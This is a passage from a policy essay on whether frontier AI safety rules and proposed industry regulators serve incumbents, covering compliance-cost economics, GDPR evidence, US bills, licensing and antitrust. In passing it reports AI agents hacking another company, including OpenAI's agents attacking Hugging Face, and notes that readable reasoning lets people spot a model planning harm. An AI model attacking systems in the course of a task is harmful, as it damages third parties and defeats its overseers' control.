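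Vipra and Korinek found much stronger competition among models behind the frontier, where entry costs less. The same $50 million would be a serious obstacle there. They also list strategic lobbying among the ways incumbents might deter new firms. If they are right about costs, a company that wanted to use compliance costs to keep rivals out would do better to extend the rules to cheaper models than to make them stricter for the most expensive ones.

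Fixed costs also do little to help a firm compete with a rival of similar size. A rule that costs Anthropic and Google $10 million each gives neither a significant advantage over the other. It could protect both from smaller firms, but then Google would benefit from Anthropic's lobbying even if it did no lobbying of its own.

Some compliance costs differ from F. The cost of monitoring customers for misuse grows with the number of customers. A compulsory delay before releasing a model costs a large seller more in lost sales, but a start-up with only enough cash for six months might not survive it. A ban on releasing model weights would affect open-weight developers of any size.

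### What an exemption changes

Now suppose the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Burden without exemption | Burden with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The smallest firm now has the advantage, because it pays nothing while the giant pays $10 million. A start-up deciding whether to enter must still consider the compliance costs it will face if it succeeds. If it has a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $500 million, it should count only a tenth of those costs. They will also come due when it is best able to pay them. The exemption therefore removes most of the rule's power to keep new firms out, though it does not reduce q to zero.

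A revenue threshold also creates a sudden jump in cost. Consider a firm that keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. Just below $500 million in revenue it earns nearly $50 million, and just above, after paying $10 million for compliance, it earns $40 million. Its profit will not return to $50 million until revenue reaches $600 million, so its owners may prefer to sell it to a larger company that already pays for compliance. The jump matters less the faster the firm is growing. A firm that doubles its revenue every year will get from $500 million to $600 million in about three months, whereas one that grows by 5 per cent a year will need nearly four years. A law could avoid the jump by phasing in its duties.

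In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that thresholds based on a model's characteristics can also come to cover firms they were never meant for. He expects the frontier to move so fast that a threshold set for today's best models will soon cover the ordinary models of smaller firms, some of which may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate frontier companies as companies. A revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly, though it could exempt a heavily funded laboratory that trains a very capable model before it has sold anything.

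With such an exemption, the theory that incumbents use the rule to keep out rivals has to change, because the rule can no longer do much to stop new firms from starting. It may still slow their growth, which Stigler thought regulation often does. The rule most burdens mid-sized firms, which are too large for the exemption and too small to absorb the cost easily.

### What happened in other industries

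Regulators began enforcing Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 25 May 2018. It restricts how firms collect and share personal data, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the law's effect on the vendors that sell advertising, host videos or count visitors for websites. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to each site as a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors it contacted.

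One week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its number of vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, and the large vendors had lost the least. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The index rose from 146 to 171 across all vendors, or 17 per cent, and from 348 to 436 among advertising vendors, or 25 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. By the end of the year, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, but advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before the law.

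Three quarters of the drop in vendors happened within days of the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. The recovery is harder to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites to show what would have happened without the law. They also had no data on prices. Regulators did not fine anyone in this market until the end of 2020, so the study cannot show what strict enforcement would have done.

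The study also doesn't test F/R directly. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have kept the large ones because those had better products or seemed legally safer. A law can therefore favour incumbents even when small competitors can afford to comply, if customers think the incumbents are legally safer to use.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a much larger effect on entry. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, they concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, which suggests that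 the law did not only stop developers from releasing apps that nobody would have wanted.

Janßen and colleagues then modelled the market's long-run state with and without the GDPR. In the model, the law reduces app use, and the benefit consumers get from apps, by about a third. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the exits and missing entrants are direct counts. These counts are of apps, not companies, and a large company can withdraw an app as easily as a small one, so they are stronger evidence of reduced innovation than of a gain for incumbents. The surviving apps also became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law.

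In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tried to measure the burden of all regulation on American businesses of every size. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with official data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. On their narrowest definition, the average was 1.34 per cent. They also checked that the measure rose among credit card companies after a strict 2009 law and fell among oil and gas producers after Congress loosened their rules in 2005.

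Trebbi and colleagues found that the share spent on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Fixed costs alone would make it highest in the smallest firms and lower at each larger size. At its peak, the share is 47 per cent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than in the largest, so the largest firms bear a burden about a quarter heavier than the smallest. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to exemptions for small businesses and the fall to fixed costs, since large firms can hand compliance to specialists. They found no evidence that inspectors are more lenient with firms of any particular size. The hypothetical law with a $500 million exemption produces the same pattern, with no burden for the smallest firm, 2 per cent for the middle one and almost none for the largest.

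These figures weaken the common claim that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most, but they provide little evidence about whether it deters new firms. The data cover only existing firms, so they omit founders who looked at the rules and gave up. Trebbi and colleagues do not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which is the cost most likely to stop a newcomer. They also leave out most outside lawyers and consultants, though surveys in finance and manufacturing suggest that these account for less than a tenth of compliance spending. A frontier developer may have a few hundred employees and spend billions on computing, so its headcount is a poor guide to whether it can afford to comply.

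Studies of single industries more often find the pattern that critics of AI regulation expect. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 2003 study by John List and others, which found that air-quality rules greatly reduced the number of new plants opening in New York State between 1980 and 1990. They also cite Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found in 1990 that American drug regulation seriously harmed small pharmaceutical companies. A single costly rule with no exemption can have a strong effect that disappears in an average over all rules and firms.

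### Effect and purpose

A rule can help incumbents even if nobody intended it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) discusses how the economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory to allow for this. American law requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Large companies can afford the very expensive trials much more easily than small ones, but the requirement also keeps dangerous and useless drugs off the market. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer after the financial crisis, and according to the article, its compliance costs led many smaller banks to close or sell out. Large banks also had to spend heavily. JPMorgan Chase told its shareholders in 2014 that it was adding 13,000 employees in three years to handle regulation and internal controls.

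It is especially hard to infer the GDPR's purpose from its effects. Google and Facebook gained market share among web vendors when the law took effect, which on its own might suggest that they had written it, but they were also among the main targets of its enforcers. According to Johnson and colleagues, the French regulator fined Google €100 million in December 2020 and another €150 million in January 2022, when it also fined Facebook €60 million.

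Evidence that firms intended a rule to hurt competitors has to come from what they did while it was being written. Hviid and Olczak cite the economist Sharon Oster, who described how American makers of brand-name drugs lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would disadvantage producers of generic drugs. Both safety trials and the rules these companies wanted made it harder for smaller firms to compete, but the lobbying shows that the companies sought that effect from the rules.

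## Whether rules for frontier AI keep rivals out

The AI safety laws that American states have passed do little to keep new firms out of the market, because their heaviest requirements apply to developers that already earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Requiring every powerful model to pass a test before release could keep out far more firms, especially if the leading companies help write the test. People who argue about regulatory capture often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of rules.

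### Whom each rule covers

The American rules depend first on how much computing is used to train a model, and most apply above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching that threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. This rough estimate covers the final training run and excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

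| Rule | Whom it covers | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (governor's veto, September 2024) | Developers of models trained above 10²⁶ operations at a cost over $100 million, and firms that spend over $10 million fine-tuning one | Safety plan and means of shutdown before training; no release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable; yearly outside audits |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
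| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill, introduced July 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Reports for all; audits for large developers; a standing outside verifier for the largest |
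| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

SB 1047 went further than the other state bills because it would have banned some releases. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Someone worried about entry barriers would instead have objected to covering smaller models. The state laws that followed mostly require developers to publish and report information, and nobody needs a state's permission to train or release a model.

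The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a more elaborate structure, with three tiers of requirements. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years, must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a government-licensed verifier, which has continuing access to its records and reports at least every six months. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day.

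Under the bill's registration rule, a large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a developer doesn't have to pass any test to file one. The government could stop a model only by emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing, and even a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

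Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covers only a "handful of companies", and not startups. That is accurate for the audits and the verifiers. But the lowest tier has no revenue or spending floor, so a startup that trained a single model above 10²⁶ operations would have to file the reports. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have to do no more than that, because the "large" tier requires revenue as well as spending. The tiers go part of the way towards regulating companies instead of models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) urged in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

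Europe's rule applies to much smaller firms. A training run at its threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million by the same rough calculation, and the duties apply regardless of revenue. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only for models below that threshold.

### What compliance costs

Good estimates of what these duties would cost a single developer are scarce. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and does not show what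 a safety framework or an audit would cost a developer.

The thresholds limit how large compliance costs can be relative to a developer's spending. Suppose compliance each year takes 20 specialists at $400,000 each and a $2 million audit. That comes to $10 million a year, or $30 million over three years. The smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier has spent $1 billion in the same period, so compliance adds 3 per cent. For a developer that has spent $10 billion, it adds 0.3 per cent, though the standing verifier would raise that figure.

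The same $30 million is much larger relative to revenue, since the smallest "large" developer may have had only $50 million in sales over three years. But such a firm is funded mainly by its investors, and people who have put in $1 billion for $50 million of sales are unlikely to pull out over another $30 million.

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than paperwork does. If the new model would bring in $500 million a month more than the old one, a 30-day delay costs fifty times the assumed annual cost of compliance. The argument that AI rules keep rivals out therefore depends mostly on rules that make developers wait or let someone refuse them permission.

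### Permission before release

Altman proposed a licence in 2023, and Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called the idea "impractical and anti-competitive", while supporting a dedicated regulator with enforceable standards. Unlike a reporting duty, a licence can be refused. Suppose an entrant expects to earn $6 billion from a market that costs $5 billion to enter. A 20 per cent chance of refusal after it has spent the money cuts its expected earnings to $4.8 billion, less than the cost of entry, so it stays out.

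The timing of the agency's decision also matters. If a firm needs a licence to release a model, it may be refused after it has already spent the money on training. If it needs a licence before training, it avoids that risk, but the agency has no model to examine and must judge the firm's plans, staff and security. Established companies can document these much more easily than a firm that is still hiring.

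Sacks focused on delay. He called a regulator of this sort "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In posts quoted by Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicted a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints, and "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". If an agency can staff only two 30-day reviews at a time and five developers submit models in the same week, the last review finishes after 90 days.

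Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains why developers would mind a delay before release. They recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A delay doesn't automatically favour incumbents. If every developer waits the same 30 days, the profitable period starts and ends later. It gets shorter for a firm at the back of the review queue, and for all the reviewed firms if a competitor outside the rule catches up while they wait. The company with the best model, usually an incumbent, has the most to lose from such a competitor.

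Supporters of mandatory review reply that the United States already has an approval process, but without published rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. In August the administration finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing models but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, objects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 drew very different responses despite having similar capabilities.

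This is a good reply to the claim that rejecting a licensing law would leave developers free to release what they like. A startup would probably find a published test easier to handle than a negotiation in the White House. Developers would still have to queue for approval, although Congress could shorten the wait by letting them go ahead if the agency missed a deadline.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

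In July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, funded by its industry and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants AI companies to provide most of the money, because testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing. The new body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

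The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above a threshold on them as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

The White House considered a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop it, and the new regulator would have answered to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards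 body* (2026). The three hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

That removes half of the FINRA model the companies say they are copying. Andrew Tuch, a law professor quoted by Le360 (2026), notes that FINRA can draft its own rules but the SEC must approve them. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds its own models and would have to compete with the body's founders, told CNBC that he did not think a small group of AI companies should set the rules for everyone.

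Hassabis's exemption may well cover Cohere, but that does not fully answer Gomez. Hassabis writes that being named a "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige", and banks and hospitals might come to insist on a certified model. An exempt firm would then lose customers without breaking any rule. Under Europe's privacy law, websites similarly kept Google and dropped its smaller competitors.

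The content of the tests could also favour the companies that help to write them. Hassabis wants the assessments to encourage watermarks on AI-generated images and reasoning that people can read. Google already has its own watermark, and a startup whose model did not reason in words would be at a disadvantage. Readable reasoning does have a safety purpose, since it helps people notice when a model is planning something harmful. But a rule that prescribes a technique instead of a result is one of Yandle's clues that someone is profiting. Hassabis accepts that the laboratories would help to design the first tests and wants the body to write its own, secret ones later.

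The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the arrangement in which bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their bonds. Those agencies lost the public's trust in 2008. The paper proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but funding decisions about what "safe" means only with non-industry money. Steele's (2026) *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* draws a similar lesson from finance and would give self-regulation only a narrow role under public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency that would also be responsible for encouraging competition.

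The FRONTIER Act takes a different approach, similar to the regulatory markets described in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), in which the government licenses private inspectors and companies choose among them. A developer picks and pays its verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have. To limit this, the bill requires a verifier to show its independence from the industry, and a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

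### Tests that a free model cannot pass

Sacks calls the FINRA plan a "Trojan horse". On a podcast quoted by Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warned that voluntary standards would become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage. Hassabis supports the first prediction, writing that mandatory standards "could quickly follow" once the tests work. Whether they would disadvantage open models depends on what the tests measure.

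A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter requests, ban customers and repair a weakness after release. If it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over downloaded copies, and a skilled user can train the refusals out of a copy. If a closed model and an open one both contain enough information to help someone make a pathogen, the closed model may pass a test of what a determined user could extract, because its filters block the request, while the open one may fail. Hassabis also wants developers to fix critical weaknesses found after release, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model.

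The critics are right that pre-release testing could burden open models most, but open and closed models do differ in how far they can be controlled after release. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when the government objected, but no order could have switched off downloaded copies. If the dangerous capability is real, a test that ignored this difference would be unfair to closed models.

Whether the burden is justified depends on how strict the test is. A test that stops open models only when they give serious help with mass-casualty weapons would leave most of the market for open models unaffected, but one that requires every developer to monitor its users would rule out open weights even for harmless models. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and report. The developer may then release the weights without having to pass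 either test.

Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country, but an American body can bar a company from the market much more easily than it can stop people from downloading a file. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American systems. A strict American test could therefore hold back Meta's open models while their Chinese competitors still circulated, which would hurt Meta without protecting Anthropic much.

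### Agreeing to slow down

American antitrust law lets each company slow its own work but generally forbids competitors to agree on limits to what they sell. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. A court could view an agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back stronger models in much the same way, whatever the reason for it.

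An example with invented numbers shows how the agreement could profit the laboratories. Two laboratories share a market worth $20 billion a year, and each can spend $4 billion to release its next model sooner. If both spend, they split the market and keep $6 billion each. If neither does, they keep $10 billion each. If only one spends, it takes $16 billion in sales and keeps $12 billion, while the other keeps $4 billion. Each laboratory earns more by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and end up with $6 billion. An enforceable promise to wait would therefore be worth $4 billion a year to each laboratory even if AI were perfectly safe, and customers would wait longer for better models.

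If faster development also raises the risk of catastrophe, the same numbers fit two laboratories that are sincerely afraid but cannot stop racing. A cartel and a safety agreement would both need to catch members who cheat and stop outsiders from overtaking them, so neither feature shows which purpose an agreement serves. Amodei's resident evaluators could help catch cheats in either case.

The type of limit is more informative. A cap on capability lets laggards catch up, so the leaders lose their advantage. A cartel would prefer a speed limit on every company, because it preserves their current order. Amodei's "speed limit" on self-improvement would be easier to defend if it applied only at the frontier and were lifted once models passed published safety tests.

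Antitrust officials are wary of exempting AI companies' safety collaboration from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's analysis supports him on sharing information about attacks and weaknesses, which the two agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust problems in cybersecurity. According to the analysis, agreements on release dates and the pace of development are much riskier. The agencies could publish guidance or review a specific plan in advance, but neither would stop private plaintiffs from suing, and only Congress can create a statutory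 exemption.

Government supervision can shield anticompetitive practices from antitrust law, as it did in the securities industry. Members of the New York Stock Exchange fixed their commissions for most of two centuries. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not reach the practice, because the SEC had the power to oversee it. The SEC had abolished fixed commissions a few weeks earlier. A standards body without a government supervisor would not have that legal protection, but its customers would also have no regulator able to end such an arrangement.

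### Do high thresholds protect small firms?

High thresholds are the usual answer to the charge of capture because they burden only the largest developers, but small firms can grow past them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that enters the "large" tier after the law is in force has 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. That is little time for a firm with no compliance staff, but the firm can predict when it will enter the tier, since it will have spent nearly $1 billion by then. Ball's warning about thresholds based on a model's characteristics applies to the bill's lowest tier. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million training run will cost $35 million in four years, and many more firms will cross that tier's threshold.

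Governments can also lower thresholds, but the designs differ in how easy they make this. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a company hoping to extend the rules to smaller competitors would need Congress to change the law. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold and can add individual models that fall below it. Hassabis's body would set its own benchmarks and update them regularly, which would give the companies that funded it some influence over which of their competitors it covered.

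Firms that build on other companies' models could bear some of the cost. The paperwork alone would hardly affect them, because a developer with $65 billion in revenue could recover $50 million by raising its prices by less than 0.1 per cent. Contracts may affect them more, and Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises businesses to review their agreements with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. The FRONTIER Act is also loosely drafted. It adds the computing used for any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so on a literal reading a startup that slightly adjusted a very large open-weight model might itself become a frontier developer. European guidelines avoid this by covering a company that modifies a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing.

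The industry also says that a patchwork of state laws burdens small firms. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this argument at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His example was conflicting laws on age verification, and he may well be right about those. The frontier laws mostly spare small firms, so the patchwork of rules on catastrophic risk burdens large developers most. The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred new state obligations on catastrophic risk, but Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws survive.

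Meta and xAI are large enough to fall under most of these rules, but they can easily afford to comply, even with a rule that copies Anthropic's existing practices. Musk, Altman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised Hassabis's plan, so they apparently did not expect it to single them out. They might also have praised it if they expected all large companies to gain at the expense of outsiders such as Cohere.

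The entry-barrier account best fits a licence required before training, and next best a compulsory release test that the leading companies help to write. It fits the laws of California, New York and Illinois badly, because a startup can operate for years before their heaviest duties apply, and nobody can refuse it permission. Europe's rules fit somewhat better, since they cover cheaper models and have no revenue floor. The FRONTIER Act fits badly, like the state laws, and its most expensive duty applies only to companies with billions in sales. Hassabis's plan would begin as a voluntary review, but would become a serious barrier if passing the test became compulsory while the established laboratories still helped to write it.

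## Selling, distracting and forestalling law as motives

State AI laws do little to keep new firms out, so critics who think the warnings serve the companies need another benefit to explain them. They have suggested that a warning might advertise how powerful a product is, draw attention away from harm the product already does, or persuade legislators that the companies have the danger under control. A company could gain in any of these ways while believing everything it said. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested in Undark in 2023 that most signatories of the Statement on AI Risk were genuinely worried, but that market forces also helped to explain the statement.

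### Danger as a sales pitch

The argument that warnings sell AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system that could kill everyone would have to be extremely capable.
2. Customers and investors pay for capability.
3. A company that warns of extinction therefore makes its product look more valuable, which gives it a commercial reason to warn.

Calo said that "doomsaying is great marketing". He thought it would work on governments too, because officials who believe AI is that powerful will not want the United States to fall behind China by underinvesting or overregulating. He found it telling that Altman signed the statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome.

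Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who accused the companies of building a moat, says their calls for caution seem meant to win over investors before the companies go public (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026). Investors will prefer the company that looks like the safest bet, and so will suppliers of computing power such as Nvidia and Google. Promoting caution makes more commercial sense than advertising raw power, because a claim that AI might end the world promotes every company that makes AI, whereas a reputation for care can help one company win business from the others.

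Anthropic needed investors. It had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its seven founders also had a personal stake, holding shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

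The timing of Amodei's warnings is weaker evidence of a sales motive than it first appears. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* less than ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. But by early December 2025 Anthropic had already hired a law firm to prepare for a listing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), so almost any warning it gave in 2026 would have fallen in the run-up to the sale. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that summer, which gave Amodei a reason to speak. He published his second essay eleven days after the listing, when Anthropic already had its money, but the founders still owned nearly all their shares and stood to gain a great deal from a higher price.

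Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share in its initial public offering but charged $83, raising more than $107 billion including shares it placed privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But investors' enthusiasm rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with extinction. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The shares touched $115.10 on their first day and closed at $81.91 three trading days later, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), which found no single proven cause for the fall.

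The reasons analysts gave for buying were also mostly ordinary. Oppenheimer, an investment bank, cited Anthropic's leading models, its growing use by businesses and its more efficient use of computing. Canaccord, another bank, expects AI to move from helping employees to completing their work, so that companies will pay for it out of their wage budgets. Canaccord's case depends on AI being very powerful, as the first premise requires, but an investor can believe that AI will do people's jobs without believing that it might kill them. OpenAI talked about revenue when it was courting investors in October, according to a source quoted by Reuters and cited by The Paypers.

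Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the stories about selling, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), partly because such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Warning of extinction would make a poor sales pitch. A company can demonstrate capability directly, with test results and free trials. Most of the growth in Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and they can see for themselves whether Claude does their work. Warning that AI might kill everyone adds little to what these customers know about the product, and it gives voters a reason to want the product banned.

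In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaigning group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) observes that even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign that AI companies have found a cunning new strategy, but it could equally be a sign that executives generally expect fear of their product to be bad for business.

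Whether a fear campaign defeats itself depends on how much it frightens legislators compared with how much it impresses buyers. Suppose investors think a company is worth $1.5 trillion under light regulation and $900 billion under strict regulation, and put the chance of strict regulation at 20 per cent. They will value it at $1.38 trillion. If an alarming essay raises that chance to 30 per cent, the value falls to $1.32 trillion. To make up the loss, the essay would have to convince investors that the company was about 4.5 per cent more valuable under either kind of regulation. These numbers are invented, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that some investors were nervous about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress and about growing public hostility to AI.

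This is a strong objection to the claim that warnings are meant to advertise power, but a weaker one to the claim that they are meant to advertise caution. A company that is already widely feared may calm both investors and voters by admitting the danger and promising to be careful. On the day of the listing, Amodei again named the risks, including loss of control, and promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety. That pledge could put off investors who want fast growth, but it could also attract the kind Rolfes has in mind.

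The closest thing to a test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But AI shares were recovering generally, and MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy. The investment site Motley Fool, quoted in *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), said the essay was not driving the price, though it thought investors welcomed the delay because it eased their worries about regulation. The delay was also not entirely news, because the prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month. The day's trading still suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

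Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes Anthropic's training delay as marketing, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. The complaint is fair, and it would apply to any company that announced a change to a private schedule. Evaluators embedded in the company could answer it if they were free to publish the dates.

Alexander also points out that people with nothing to sell share the companies' fears. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. The survey is good evidence that people can fear AI without having a product to advertise, but weaker evidence of how loudly a company with shares to sell would choose to express the same fear.

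### Crowding out present harms

Legislators, journalists and the public have limited attention, so talk of extinction could leave less of it for the harms AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Those harms are expensive for companies to fix, whereas a hypothetical catastrophe costs them little for now. Companies would therefore gain by talking about extinction. Calo predicted that action against extinction risk would amount to white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. That was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now that Amodei wants government agencies to be able to block new models.

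Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, made the same complaint to the Associated Press in September 2026. The article lists subjects the companies would be glad to avoid, including the environmental effects of data centres, mass surveillance, the use of AI in war and hacking by AI agents. Hacking is a poor example, because Amodei's essay that month was largely about AI agents that had hacked another company. Data centres are a better one, but voters had not forgotten about them. Khaleej Times said AI had arguably helped bring about a "data-center-skeptic Democratic tsunami" in the November midterm elections, after weeks of warnings from the heads of AI companies. If the companies had hoped to change the subject, they failed, though even a failed attempt would be some evidence of their motives.

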